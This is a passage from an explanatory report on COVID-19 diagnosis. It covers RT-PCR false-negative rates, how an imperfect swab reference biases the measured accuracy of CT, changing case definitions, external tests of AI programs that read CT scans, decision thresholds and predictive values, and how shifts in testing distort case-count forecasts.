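*The Many Faces of COVID-19 at a Glance* (Al Khalil, Absi and colleagues, 2021) reports the figures for Cochrane's first version, including a confidence interval for specificity of 4% to 56%. The 20 studies are those in *Diagnostic value of chest computed tomography imaging for COVID-19*, and the guideline is *Chemoprophylaxis, diagnosis, treatments, and discharge management of COVID-19*. Specificity varies with the patients, the readers, and how many of the "uninfected" patients had infections that the swab missed.

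The first limitation Ai and colleagues listed was that using an insensitive swab test as the reference may have made CT's specificity look too low and its sensitivity too high.

### How often RT-PCR misses an infection

In the laboratory, RT-PCR detects very small amounts of viral genetic material. *Complementary Roles of RT-PCR and Next-Generation Sequencing in Post-Vaccination SARS-CoV-2 Infection* distinguishes this analytical sensitivity from clinical sensitivity, the chance of detecting the infection in a patient. Clinical sensitivity is lower because the swab may not pick up any virus, which depends heavily on when it is taken.

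Kucirka, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in False-Negative Rate*, pooled seven studies with 1,330 samples from the nose or throat. They assumed that symptoms begin five days after exposure and fitted a curve to the share of infected people who tested negative on each day.

| Days since exposure | Infected people who test negative | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% to 100% |
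| 4 | 67% | 27% to 94% |
| 5 (symptoms begin) | 38% | 18% to 65% |
| 8 | 20% | 12% to 30% |
| 21 | 66% | 54% to 77% |

Even on day 8, when it was most sensitive, the swab test missed about one infection in five. If 45% of a group are infected, 14% of those who test negative that day are actually infected.

The true rates may be higher, because most of the seven studies counted a person as infected only after at least one positive swab, which leaves out anyone whose swabs were all negative. The late figures could instead be too high, because some people who tested negative after three weeks had probably cleared the virus. Such a result may be correct for a doctor deciding whether to end a patient's isolation, but a developer who used it to label a scan from the same day would mislabel the scan if the lungs still showed COVID-19 pneumonia.

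Other studies found a similar course. *Insight into the practical performance of RT-PCR testing for SARS-CoV-2* describes 60 people with symptoms, among whom antibody tests identified three infections that RT-PCR had missed. The estimated false-negative rate was 34% on the day symptoms began and 11% four days later. Wikramaratna, Paton and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the false-negative test probability of SARS-CoV-2 by RT-PCR*, found that throat swabs, the kind used at Tongji, were less likely to detect an infection than swabs from the back of the nose.

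A single overall false-negative rate for the first RT-PCR test is hard to defend. Arevalo-Rodriguez, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2020) reviewed 34 studies with 12,057 confirmed cases, including the Wuhan study, in *False-negative results of initial RT-PCR assays for COVID-19*. They estimate that the first swab would miss between 2% and 54% of infections in comparable settings, and they rate the certainty of this evidence as very low.

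### What an imperfect reference does to the score

Suppose that 60% of a group are infected, that RT-PCR detects 70% of infections and never gives a false positive, and that CT detects 97% of infections and correctly clears 90% of uninfected people. Suppose also that the two tests err independently, so that CT does equally well on infected people whether or not the swab detected them. In a group of 10,000:

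| | Infected, swab positive | Infected, swab negative | Not infected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CT positive | 4,074 | 1,746 | 400 |
| CT negative | 126 | 54 | 3,600 |
| Total | 4,200 | 1,800 | 4,000 |

A researcher who knows only the swab results can't tell the last two columns apart and treats all 5,800 people in them as uninfected. CT is negative in 54 + 3,600 = 3,654 of them, so its measured specificity is 63%, although its true specificity is 90%. Of the 2,146 people the researcher counts as false positives, 1,746 are infected.

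In general, let p be the prevalence, s the sensitivity of RT-PCR, t the sensitivity of CT and c the true specificity of CT. If RT-PCR gives no false positives, then

measured specificity = [p(1 − s)(1 − t) + (1 − p)c] / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

The numerator of the measured specificity is the number of infected people whom both tests miss plus the number of uninfected people whom CT clears. The denominator is the number of people with a negative swab. Measured sensitivity stays at 97% because everyone with a positive swab is infected and the two tests' errors are independent.

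The distortion grows with prevalence. If only 5% of the group were infected, the same two tests would give a measured specificity of 89%, almost the true value, because hardly any of the negative swabs would come from infected people. Measuring the specificity of CT against a swab was especially unreliable in Wuhan in January 2020, because so many of the patients tested were infected.

The same reasoning works in reverse, starting from the Wuhan table. If RT-PCR gave no false positives, and CT was as sensitive to the infections RT-PCR missed as to those RT-PCR detected, then each possible sensitivity of RT-PCR implies a number of infected patients and a true specificity for CT.

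| Assumed RT-PCR sensitivity | Infected patients, of 1,014 | Implied true specificity of CT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 601 | 25% |
| 90% | 668 | 30% |
| 80% | 751 | 38% |
| 70% | 859 | 62% |
| 66% | 911 | 91% |

All five rows fit the published table exactly. The data from the 1,014 patients can't be used to tell whether CT in Wuhan was an excellent test and the swab a poor one, or the reverse, without outside information about the swab. The evidence on the swab's false negatives isn't precise enough to decide. The conclusion about CT depends on where the swab's sensitivity falls between 66% and 100%, and the plausible values cover most of that range.

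Results from repeated swabs count against the rows more favorable to CT. If CT's specificity looked low mainly because RT-PCR missed infections, studies that repeated the swab should find a higher specificity. The meta-analysis cited by the guideline found a pooled specificity of 35% in studies that repeated RT-PCR and 37% overall. This suggests that many of the people counted as false positives did not have COVID-19. It isn't conclusive, because a second swab may miss the same people as the first. Kucirka and colleagues mention a patient whose nasal swabs were negative throughout the illness, although fluid from the windpipe tested positive.

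The independence assumption is also doubtful. Very early in an infection, both tests may miss the same people because there is little virus to find and nothing to see on a scan. If CT detects only 60% of the infections that the swab misses, and the rest of the example is unchanged, measured specificity rises to 74%, closer to the true 90%. Measured sensitivity is still 97%, but CT detects only 5,154 of the 6,000 infected people, or 86%. Late in the illness, the swab may miss infections that CT detects, because the virus is gone from the throat but the pneumonia is still visible.

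### Models trained and scored on RT-PCR labels

If a diagnostic model replaced CT in this example and classified everyone correctly, it would label all 6,000 infected people in the group of 10,000 positive, including the 1,800 whom the swab missed. The researcher would count those 1,800 as errors because their swabs were negative, so the model would get a specificity of 69% and an accuracy of 82%. A model that reproduced the swab results would score 100% on both while missing three in ten infections.

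Scoring a model against RT-PCR labels therefore cannot show that it beats RT-PCR, because every disagreement counts as an error by the model. Nor does a model's 97% sensitivity show that it is better than a swab with 70% sensitivity, because the 97% is a share of the people whom the swab detected and the 70% is a share of all infected people. Showing an advantage over the swab requires a reference that is more accurate than one swab and independent of the image, such as several swabs over a week followed by an antibody test.

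RT-PCR labels also affect training. In the example, 1,800 of the 5,800 images labelled as uninfected, or 31%, come from infected people. If the swab misses 30% of infections regardless of how the lungs look, a group of similar images in which a share p is infected will have positive labels on a share 0.7p. The network can still rank patients correctly, but its scores will be too low. In a group where 65% are infected, only 45.5% of the labels are positive, so a network with a threshold of 0.5 would classify all of them as uninfected. In practice, the misses depend somewhat on the lungs, because patients scanned three weeks into the illness test negative more often. A network could therefore learn to classify the healing stage of COVID-19 pneumonia as something else.

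Roberts and colleagues rated the risk of bias from labelling as low in the 23 papers with private data and labels from RT-PCR or antibody tests. That rating is fair if these labels are compared with ones read off the image. But one throat swab on the first day of fever gives a much weaker negative label than several swabs and an antibody test, and readers can't tell which a paper used if it mentions only "RT-PCR".

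### Who counted as a case in China

Many developers also relied, directly or indirectly, on official case classifications. Of the 32 papers with private data in Roberts and colleagues' review, 21 used data from mainland China, where the official case definition changed repeatedly in early 2020. Tsang and colleagues list seven versions of the national guideline in seven weeks.

| Version | In force from | Main change |
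| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 January | A case needs a link to Wuhan, four clinical signs of viral pneumonia and a matching genome sequence |
| 2 | 18 January | PCR can replace sequencing, and antibiotics no longer need to have failed |
| 3 | 22 January | Only the severity categories change |
| 4 | 27 January | A link to other affected areas is enough, with two of three clinical signs |
| 5 | 4 February | In Hubei only, doctors can confirm a case without a laboratory test |
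| 6 | 18 February | The Hubei exception ends |
| 7 | 3 March | Antibody tests can also confirm a case |

Under the fifth version of the guideline, a patient in Hubei with matching symptoms and pneumonia on a chest image counted as a "clinically diagnosed" case. This applied only in Hubei, and the rest of China and the world still required laboratory confirmation, according to a WHO explanation quoted in Pharmaceutical Technology. The guideline dates from 4 February, but Hubei began applying the rule on 12 February, according to *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media*.

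WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 13 February records that Hubei reported 14,840 cases overnight, of which 13,332 were clinically diagnosed. WHO left the clinically diagnosed cases out of its count for consistency and asked China when they had occurred. A day later, WHO (2020) listed 36,602 laboratory-confirmed and 15,384 clinically diagnosed cases in Hubei. Of the 4,823 new cases that day, 3,095 (64%) were clinically diagnosed.

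The rule made sense for a province that couldn't test everyone and wanted to isolate patients quickly, but it was a poor basis for labelling training data. A developer who collected scans in Hubei that week and labelled every official case as COVID-19 would have taken most of the labels from the images themselves, the circularity described in the previous section. It is unclear how many did so. Roberts and colleagues faulted two papers for diagnosing COVID-19 inconsistently. By the time *Radiology* accepted the Wuhan study, on 25 February, China had removed CT from its definition of a confirmed case.

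### Whom other countries tested

*Coronavirus Disease Case Definitions, Diagnostic Testing Criteria, and Surveillance in 25 Countries* (Suthar, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) compares the rules in force on 1 January 2021 in the 25 countries with the most reported cases. All 25 required a diagnostic test for a confirmed case, but seven didn't specify which kind, and ten accepted an antigen test, which is generally less sensitive than RT-PCR. Sixteen countries also had a category for probable cases, and ten of these let chest imaging count towards it.

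The rules on who could be tested differed even more. Eight countries tested people without symptoms, eight tested them only if they had been exposed to a case, and nine tested only people with symptoms. An infected person without symptoms who had a chest X-ray for a cracked rib could therefore appear in one country's data as a COVID-19 case with clear lungs and in another's as a healthy control.

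Suthar and colleagues describe patients in Nottingham, England, who had symptoms of COVID-19 early in the pandemic but did not qualify for a test because they had no history of travel or known contact with a case. Researchers later found the virus in stored samples, and its genome showed that most of the patients had caught it locally. The hospital would have archived any chest X-rays taken at the time under some other illness.

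### One patient, several labels

Suppose a man infected with SARS-CoV-2 has a fever, a cough, a blood count that suggests a viral infection and patches in both lungs on CT. He knows of no contact with a case, and any throat swab he has comes back negative. His official status, and the label a developer would probably give his scan, depend on where he lives and when he falls ill.

| Place and date | Official status | Probable label |
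| --- | --- | --- |
| Wuhan, 20 January 2020 | Suspected case | Control, or left out |
| Wuhan, 14 February 2020 | Clinically diagnosed case | COVID-19 |
| Wuhan, 25 February 2020 | Suspected case | Control, or left out |
| Nottingham, February 2020 | Not eligible for a test | Other pneumonia |
| A country that accepts imaging for probable cases, January 2021 | Probable case, if he meets the other criteria | COVID-19 or left out, as the developer chooses |

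The scan is the same in every row, so a developer who merged data from these places would train the network to label identical scans differently. The network could reduce its training error by using features that identify the hospital, so inconsistent labels are another possible cause of shortcut learning.

Controls from before the pandemic can't include missed infections, but they reintroduce the differences between sources that misled the models in Washington. Using controls from the same hospitals and months as the COVID-19 images removes those differences but can include missed infections. The share of controls who are infected depends on prevalence when they are collected. With a swab that detects 70% of infections, 31% of people who test negative are infected when prevalence is 60%, compared with 1.6% when it is 5%. It is therefore better to collect controls in the weeks after a surge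 than at its peak, provided the COVID-19 images come from the same weeks, when there are fewer patients.

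## CT programs tested in other countries and hospitals

Developers set a CT program's weights, and usually its operating threshold, using patients from elsewhere before a new hospital receives it. Three projects from the pandemic help show how well such programs work in new hospitals. An American-led team trained a model on infected patients from China, Italy and Japan, a German team sent the same 500 scans to four companies, and 20 French hospitals gathered more than 10,000 patients under one protocol.

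The accuracy of human readers is the natural benchmark for these programs. For people with suspected COVID-19, Cochrane's pooled sensitivity and specificity are 87% and 78% for CT, 73% and 73% for X-rays (17 studies), and 89% and 72% for lung ultrasound (15 studies). In people without symptoms, CT missed nearly half of the infections but was negative in 91% of the uninfected. The reviewers conclude that CT and ultrasound are more useful for ruling out COVID-19 than for distinguishing it from other lung infections.

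### A model trained on patients from three countries

*Artificial intelligence for the detection of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest CT* (Harmon, Sanford and colleagues, 2020) used scans of 2,617 patients, 922 of them infected. All but one of the infected patients came from four hospitals, one in Hubei, two in Milan and one in Tokyo. The uninfected patients came from a hospital in Syracuse, New York, from the NIH, and from a public collection of scans with lung nodules.

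A first network found the lungs and cropped the scan around them, partly to keep the classifier from relying on things like the isolation bags around patients in Hubei. The team then trained two versions of the classifier, one that took in the whole lung region, resized to a standard shape, and one that took in several blocks of lung and averaged their scores.

The team had kept 1,337 patients, 326 of them infected, out of training. On these patients, the whole-lung version had a sensitivity of 84%, a specificity of 93% and an AUC of 0.949. It gave about a third as many false positives as Cochrane's human readers and missed slightly more infections.

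However, the team included infected patients only if a radiologist had seen COVID-19 pneumonia on the scan, so the 84% sensitivity does not cover infected patients with clear lungs. The specificity is also doubtful, because infected and uninfected patients came from different places and a network could learn to recognise the source, as the X-ray models at the University of Washington had. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that the separate populations limited their test.

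The network wrongly flagged 10% of 140 Syracuse patients with other laboratory-confirmed pneumonias, but only 4% to 6% of patients scanned because of cancer, some of them also from Syracuse. This suggests that it didn't rely only on which hospital a scan came from, since it would then have flagged both groups equally often.

The program flagged 7 of 51 bacterial pneumonias (14%), 3 of 18 fungal ones (17%) and 3 of 61 viral ones (5%) as COVID-19. The low viral figure looks encouraging because radiologists find viral pneumonia the hardest to distinguish from COVID-19, but with only 61 patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 14%.

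To simulate a new hospital, the team removed the Tokyo patients from the training data, retrained both versions and tested them on all 109 infected patients from Tokyo. The whole-lung version found 87 of them (80%) and the block version found 74 (68%). The Tokyo data included no uninfected patients, so the team couldn't measure false positives there.

Both versions did worse on 15 patients from the smaller Milan group, which the team never used for training. They classified between 53% and 60% of these patients correctly. Ten of the 15 had advanced pneumonia with dense patches in both lungs, whereas patients in Hubei typically had their scan on the day of their positive swab.

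### Four commercial programs in Germany

*Commercial AI solutions in detecting COVID-19 pneumonia in chest CT* (Jungmann, Müller and colleagues, 2021) measured false positives directly. The researchers approached nine companies between June 2020 and February 2021, and four took part: contextflow, icometrix, Infervision and Siemens. All four programs were still in development. The researchers had no agreement to publish results by company name, so they identified the companies by number.

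Each company received the same 500 scans from hospitals in Mainz and Cologne, ran its own program and returned a yes or no for each scan. Fifty of the scans came from infected patients, but the companies did not know the number. The other 450 dated from 2018, so none of those patients can have had COVID-19. The researchers had picked 400 of them at random and 50 because they showed ground-glass patches. Two radiologists read the same scans, also without clinical information.

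| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scans analysed | 497 | 174 | 498 | 498 | 498 | 498 |
| Infections found | 46 of 48 | 30 of 39 | 30 of 48 | 41 of 48 | 44 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Sensitivity | 96% | 77% | 62% | 85% | 92% | 79% |
| Specificity | 62% | 31% | 80% | 60% | 88% | 92% |
| Positive predictive value | 21% | 24% | 25% | 19% | 44% | 50% |
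| False positives, scans with ground-glass patches | 86 of 101 | 30 of 49 | 55 of 102 | 48 of 102 | 49 of 102 | 34 of 102 |
| False positives, scans without them | 85 of 348 | 63 of 86 | 35 of 348 | 132 of 348 | 7 of 348 | 4 of 348 |

Program 2 accepted only scans without contrast agent, a dye that makes blood vessels stand out. The researchers left out two infected patients whose scans showed no convincing sign of the disease, so sensitivity is again the share of visible cases that the program detected.

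Published results for two of the four programs, based on their developers' own data, showed a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 83%. None of the four reached both figures when tested in Germany.

The resemblance between COVID-19 and other diseases explains only some of the false positives. On scans with ground-glass patches from another cause, the radiologists also did badly, wrongly suspecting COVID-19 in a third to a half. On scans without such patches, the radiologists gave false positives in 1% or 2% and the programs in 10% to 73%. Some of these scans showed other abnormalities, such as a tumour, fluid around the lung or congested veins, which the radiologists evidently recognised as something else.

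The programs also flagged different patients. On the scans with ground-glass patches, kappa was 0.37 for the pair of programs that agreed best and close to zero for four of the six pairs. A hospital would therefore have isolated different people depending on which program it used.

*Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Pneumonia CT Using AI Analysis* reports a similar gap in a single-centre test of another prototype on 144 patients. The software and a radiologist both had a sensitivity of 80.8%, but the software had a specificity of 50%, compared with 97.2% for the radiologist.

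### Twenty French hospitals and one protocol

The German study compared patients from 2020 with patients from 2018, whereas the French STOIC project drew both groups from the same emergency departments in the same weeks. *Study of Thoracic CT in COVID-19*, by Revel, Boussouar and colleagues, included 10,735 people who came to 20 university hospitals in March and April 2020 with suspected COVID-19 and had both a CT scan and a swab. RT-PCR was positive in 60% of them, counting swabs repeated within a week.

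Twenty radiologists read the scans without knowing the swab results or the symptoms, using criteria from the French Society of Radiology. They could call a scan positive only if it showed ground-glass patches mainly near the outer edge of the lungs and none of several signs of bacterial infection, such as mucus plugging the airways. Sensitivity and specificity were both 80%, and junior readers did as well as senior ones.

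The measured specificity is probably a little too low because some first swabs missed infections. Of the 1,041 patients with a positive scan and a negative first swab, 430 had another swab, and 169 of these (39%) were infected. If the same share of the other 611 were infected, specificity would rise to 84%. That figure is probably too high, since doctors presumably repeated the swab when they were most suspicious.

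The project then supplied the data for a public competition, which Boulogne, Lorenz and colleagues (2023) describe in *The STOIC2021 COVID-19 AI challenge*. Participants developed their methods on 2,000 public scans. The finalists submitted their code, and the organisers used it to train models on scans of 9,724 patients, most of which the participants could not access.

The organisers ranked the teams on how well they predicted which infected patients would die or need a breathing tube within a month, and the winner had an AUC of 0.815. They also measured how well each program detected infection, but this didn't count towards the ranking. The winner's AUC for infection was 0.616, while the best single program reached 0.845 and the average of three programs reached 0.849.

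An AUC of 0.845 is roughly what a test with 76% sensitivity and 76% specificity would have, if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width. The French radiologists did slightly better, with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The comparison isn't quite fair to the programs, because the teams had no incentive to work on detecting infection. But it is some evidence that even thousands of scans collected under one protocol don't produce the AUC of 0.949 that Harmon and colleagues reported. The French patients were also harder to classify, since some infected people had clear lungs and the uninfected had come to hospital with chest symptoms.

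The test patients were a random sample from the same 20 hospitals, so the competition was an internal validation. It can't show how well the programs would work in another country.

### Who had a scan, and what else was wrong with them

Each country's CT policy determined whose scans developers could collect. In France, the health authority advised CT for people who were short of breath or had low blood oxygen, but not for screening people without chest symptoms. In Texas, doctors at UT Southwestern Medical Center used CT mainly when a patient was getting worse or might have a blood clot in the lung, as Nguyen, Kay and colleagues (2021) explain in *Deep Learning–Based COVID-19 Pneumonia Classification Using Chest CT Images*.

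| Place | Infected patients who had a CT scan |
| --- | --- |
| Hubei | Patients at fever clinics, usually on the day of a positive swab |
| Milan, larger group | People arriving with symptoms or a known exposure |
| Milan, smaller group | Mostly inpatients, often late in the illness |
| Tokyo | Passengers from the cruise ship *Diamond Princess* and local patients |
| France | Emergency patients who were breathless or low on oxygen |
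| Texas | Patients getting worse, or with a suspected clot |

These rules mostly affect sensitivity. The false-positive rate depends on why the uninfected had their scans. In Harmon and colleagues' test it ranged from 2.7% to 27.3% among Syracuse patients, depending on the reason for the scan, with general evaluations at the low end and emergency and trauma care at the high end. (27.3% is exactly 3 in 11, so the group behind it may have been tiny.)

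If the true false-positive rates are 5% for cancer check-ups and 27% for emergency patients, a hospital where four-fifths of the uninfected patients come for cancer check-ups and the rest are emergencies would have an overall rate of about 9%. With the proportions reversed, the rate would be about 23% with the same program, threshold and scanner.

The diseases in the training data also matter. An Iranian dataset that Nguyen and colleagues used contained 95 people with COVID-19 and 282 with normal lungs, but nobody with any other type of pneumonia. A network can do well on such data by treating any abnormality as COVID-19. In a hospital with many cases of influenza, heart failure or bacterial pneumonia, it would wrongly flag a large share of uninfected patients as having COVID-19.

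Nguyen and colleagues trained nine copies of one network on different combinations of data from Texas, China, Iran and Russia. The copies trained on data from only one place had AUCs of 0.826 for Texas, 0.988 for China and 0.873 for Iran on held-out scans from the same dataset. On any dataset that a copy hadn't trained on, its AUC fell to around 0.5, the same as guessing. The copy trained on Iranian data was right about only 38% of the Texan patients, compared with the 29% it would have got right by calling all of them infected.

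Adding a country's scans to the training data improved accuracy on test scans from that country, but not on scans from countries still not included. Results were more encouraging in *Deep COVID DeteCT*, a study with 13 institutions in eight countries, where adding sites outside China to the training data raised accuracy and AUC above 0.8 at most test sites.

The scans also differ. Nguyen and colleagues' Texan scans came from three makes of scanner and had slices between 0.9 and 3 mm thick, while the Chinese slices were between 1 and 5 mm. A thick slice averages more tissue into each pixel, which can blur a small ground-glass patch or make a vessel look like one. Some Chinese files also stored brightness on a relative scale from 0 to 255 instead of in the standard density units that CT scanners produce.

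The use of contrast agent also differed between groups. In Jungmann and colleagues' study, it was present in 16% of infected patients' scans and 70% of other patients' scans, because doctors had ordered the scans for different reasons. Contrast made no significant difference for the prototype tested on 144 patients, but commercial programs may not all be as robust.

Human readers' accuracy seems to hold up better across settings when they use the same definitions. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Meta-Analysis Reveals About CT Diagnosis of COVID-19* summarises a meta-analysis of 42 studies that all used the RSNA's categories or CO-RADS. Typical findings had a pooled sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and neither differed significantly by region or national income. This makes it less likely that differences between patients alone caused the programs' failures.

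### A threshold fixed elsewhere

Some of the accuracy a program loses at a new hospital comes from its threshold, which the hospital can adjust without retraining the program. When Harmon and colleagues' block version was trained without the Tokyo patients, it had a sensitivity of 75% across the whole test set at the usual threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.376 raised sensitivity to about 84% and reduced specificity from 95.1% to 92.8%, which meant about 36 more infections found and about 23 more false positives. However, the team chose the new threshold using the test patients themselves, so a hospital that chose a threshold on some patients and used it on others would probably gain less.

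An experiment at four British hospital groups (NHS trusts) shows the effect. It used health records instead of scans, but thresholds work the same way for both. In *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) trained a model at each trust and set its threshold for a sensitivity of 85%. They then used each model at the other three trusts, first with its original threshold and then with one set on local patients. The table averages the results of the three imported models at each trust.

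| Trust | Sensitivity, imported threshold | Sensitivity, local threshold | AUC with either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford | 76% | 80% | 0.87 |
| Portsmouth | 67% | 79% | 0.87 |
| Birmingham | 71% | 88% | 0.86 |
| Bedfordshire | 86% | 86% | 0.92 |

The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so an external validation that reported only the AUC would not have shown the drop to 67%. For the same reason, a new threshold can't fix a program whose AUC has fallen to 0.5, as happened with Nguyen and colleagues' program.

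Setting a local threshold also requires local patients with reliable labels. To measure a sensitivity of about 85% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs about 200 infected patients. Early in an outbreak it doesn't have that many, and by the time it does, the patients may have changed. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) gives an X-ray example of such a change. A model trained at the University of Chicago had an AUC of 0.76 on patients from the first year of the pandemic, but 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that ran to the end of 2021.

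### What a positive result is worth

Positive predictive value depends on prevalence, so a program's results would be much more useful in some places than in others even if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same everywhere. Suppose that a hospital uses a program on 10,000 people, and that its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, better than any of the German programs achieved.

| Prevalence | Infected, called positive | Not infected, called positive | Infected, called negative | Positive predictive value |
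| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 500 | 90% |
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 50 | 32% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 10 | 8% |

At 50% prevalence, nine in ten positive results are correct, but at 1% only one in twelve is, because there are 99 uninfected people for every infected one and a tenth of the uninfected people test positive.

Jungmann and colleagues used a prevalence of 10%, lower than the 19% to 77% in earlier external tests, and note that ordinary practice would often be lower still. Program 1 had a positive predictive value of 21% in their test. With the same sensitivity and specificity at 1% prevalence, it would be about 2.5%, or one infection for every 40 alerts. (They also write that a lower prevalence would reduce specificity. It wouldn't, unless the uninfected patients changed as well.)

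The French data show the reverse problem. Among patients scanned more than five days after their symptoms began, Revel and colleagues found a positive predictive value of 97% but a negative predictive value of only 32%, so about two in three patients with a negative scan were infected. The negative predictive value was low mainly because 92% of this group had COVID-19. That prevalence was partly a result of missing records. Hospitals had not recorded when symptoms began for 86% of patients with a negative swab and 31% of those with a positive one, so most uninfected patients were left out of the analysis.

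### The cost of each kind of error

A false positive puts a patient without COVID-19 into isolation and may stop doctors from looking for the real cause. Bacterial pneumonia needs antibiotics, and fluid in the lungs from heart failure needs different treatment, but both can look like COVID-19 on CT. Doctors relying only on Harmon and colleagues' model would have wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 7 of the 51 patients with bacterial pneumonia.

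An uninfected patient who tests positive on the program may also catch the virus, because a hospital without enough single rooms will put patients with COVID-19 together. If the hospital chose those patients by the program's result at 5% prevalence, 950 of the 1,400 people on the ward would be uninfected and sharing rooms with 450 infected patients.

A false negative sends an infected patient to an open ward, where staff take fewer precautions. Some infected people have normal scans, and a program that analyzes only the lungs can't be expected to detect them. In the French study, 1,274 (27%) of the 4,689 patients with a negative CT reading were infected. If hospitals had used the scan alone to assign patients to open wards, a room with four such patients would have contained at least one infected person about 72% of the time.

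For the program in the table above, the same risk is 34% at 50% prevalence and 2% at 5%. The main danger therefore shifts from false negatives during a surge to false positives when the disease is rare. A hospital that keeps one threshold throughout an epidemic will have the wrong balance between these errors for part of it.

Guillaume Herpe's team in Poitiers cited the danger of missed infections to argue for CT, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *French group advocates CT for COVID-19 diagnosis*. Swabs miss some infections, and infected people whom the hospital doesn't isolate can spread the virus. This is a good reason not to trust a single negative swab in a patient with typical symptoms, but a weaker reason to rely on CT, which missed a fifth of the infected patients in the STOIC study.

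### Triage where tests are scarce

The case for CT is strongest when swab results come too late to decide where to send a patient. Revel and colleagues report that doctors in northern Italy used CT to take 29% of patients out of the COVID-19 pathway because their scans were normal or showed another disease. The Fleischner Society, an international group of chest specialists, recommends CT when a shortage of RT-PCR would delay isolation or treatment, according to *Performance of AI Approaches for COVID-19 Diagnosis Using Chest CT Scans*. The society also accepts CT for patients with at least moderate symptoms and a suspected false-negative swab.

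Cochrane offers some support for that second use. Of 177 people whose first swab was negative and a later one positive, 76% had a positive CT scan, although the confidence interval runs from 45% to 92%. In *The accuracy of chest CT in the diagnosis of COVID-19*, an overview of earlier reviews, Park, Freer and colleagues (2021) similarly see a possible role for CT in a limited number of hospital patients, particularly after an inconclusive swab.

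CT can also help to ration swabs. Suppose that 1,000 patients have had a scan for some other reason, 50 of them are infected, and the hospital can test only 250. Swabbing 250 at random would reach about 12 infected patients. With Cochrane's figures for CT, about 250 scans would be positive, and swabbing those patients would reach about 43 infected patients. Five in six of the positive scans would be wrong, but a false positive leads only to a swab and a short wait.

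Jungmann and colleagues think that programs could eventually provide such an alert. But a program has to add to what a radiologist can already do. In their test, Program 1 flagged 217 patients, 46 of them infected, and the first radiologist flagged 100, 44 of them infected. A hospital using the program instead of the radiologist would swab 117 more patients to find two more infections. That makes sense only if no radiologist can read the scans in time.

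There is little evidence from actual use. *Deep learning-based model for detecting 2019 novel coronavirus pneumonia* describes an early prospective test on 27 consecutive patients at Renmin Hospital in Wuhan. The program did about as well as an expert radiologist and, according to the paper, reduced radiologists' reading time by 65%. Saving time is a plausible benefit, but 27 patients are far too few to measure errors that might affect one patient in ten. Jungmann and colleagues called for randomised trials to measure the effect on treatment and the harm from false positives.

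Recent work still focuses on whether the programs work at other hospitals at all. In *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, a narrative review, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) call generalisation to other hospitals a primary concern and question whether many published models are ready for wide use. They also warn of alert fatigue, in which staff start to ignore a system that is usually wrong. In *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, Masoomi, Al-Kandari and colleagues (2026) kept a Kuwaiti hospital's X-rays out of training to use as an external test, and they still describe COVID-19 as difficult to distinguish from other viral pneumonias.

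Laboratory tests now diagnose COVID-19, so CT triage would be most useful if a new lung virus spread before enough tests were available. A program would have to be ready within weeks to help. Harmon and colleagues needed more than 900 infected patients from several hospitals, and their paper appeared in mid-August 2020, when Wuhan could already process a million swabs a day.

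## Forecasts built on national case counts

The rules on who could get a swab also affected the daily case counts that governments published, which forecasting models learned from. These models estimate how fast the counts of recent weeks are growing or shrinking and project them forward, sometimes with added assumptions about how the virus spreads. The published counts serve the same purpose for a forecasting model as labels do for an X-ray classifier. A change in testing can raise or lower the counts even when the epidemic hasn't changed.

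### Infections and reported cases

Let I be the number of new infections in a week, a the ascertainment rate (the share of infections that testing finds and official counts record) and F the number of false positives. Then

reported cases = a × I + F

F matters mainly in mass testing, so it can be left out for now. The ascertainment rate, a, is the share of infected people who get tested multiplied by the share of those the test detects. If 40% of infected people get a swab and the swab detects 80% of them, a is 32%.

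A low but steady ascertainment rate (the share of infections that are detected) does little harm to a forecast of reported cases, because the count is too low by the same factor every week and still grows at the right speed. If the rate changes, reported cases and infections grow at different speeds. For exponential growth, the growth rate of reported cases is the growth rate of infections plus the growth rate of the ascertainment rate. In the table, one country has constant infections and doubles the share it finds every week, while another has infections that double every week and always finds 5%, so reported cases double weekly in both.

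| Week | Infections, flat epidemic | Share found | Infections, doubling epidemic | Share found | Reported cases in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5% | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10% | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 20% | 40,000 | 5% | 2,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 40% | 80,000 | 5% | 4,000 |

A model given only the last column will forecast 8,000 cases in week 5 and 16,000 in week 6 for both countries. In the flat epidemic, 16,000 cases would be impossible because only 10,000 people are infected each week.

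Doubling the number of tests doesn't always double the cases found, because laboratories short of tests usually start with the sickest patients, and the extra tests go to people who are less likely to be infected. But testing in the United States grew from fewer than 300 people a day in late February 2020 to more than 10,000 a day in early March, as Tsang and colleagues note in their study of China's case definitions. Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020) point out in *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices on estimates of COVID-19* that most methods for estimating the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, assume that the share of cases detected stays constant.

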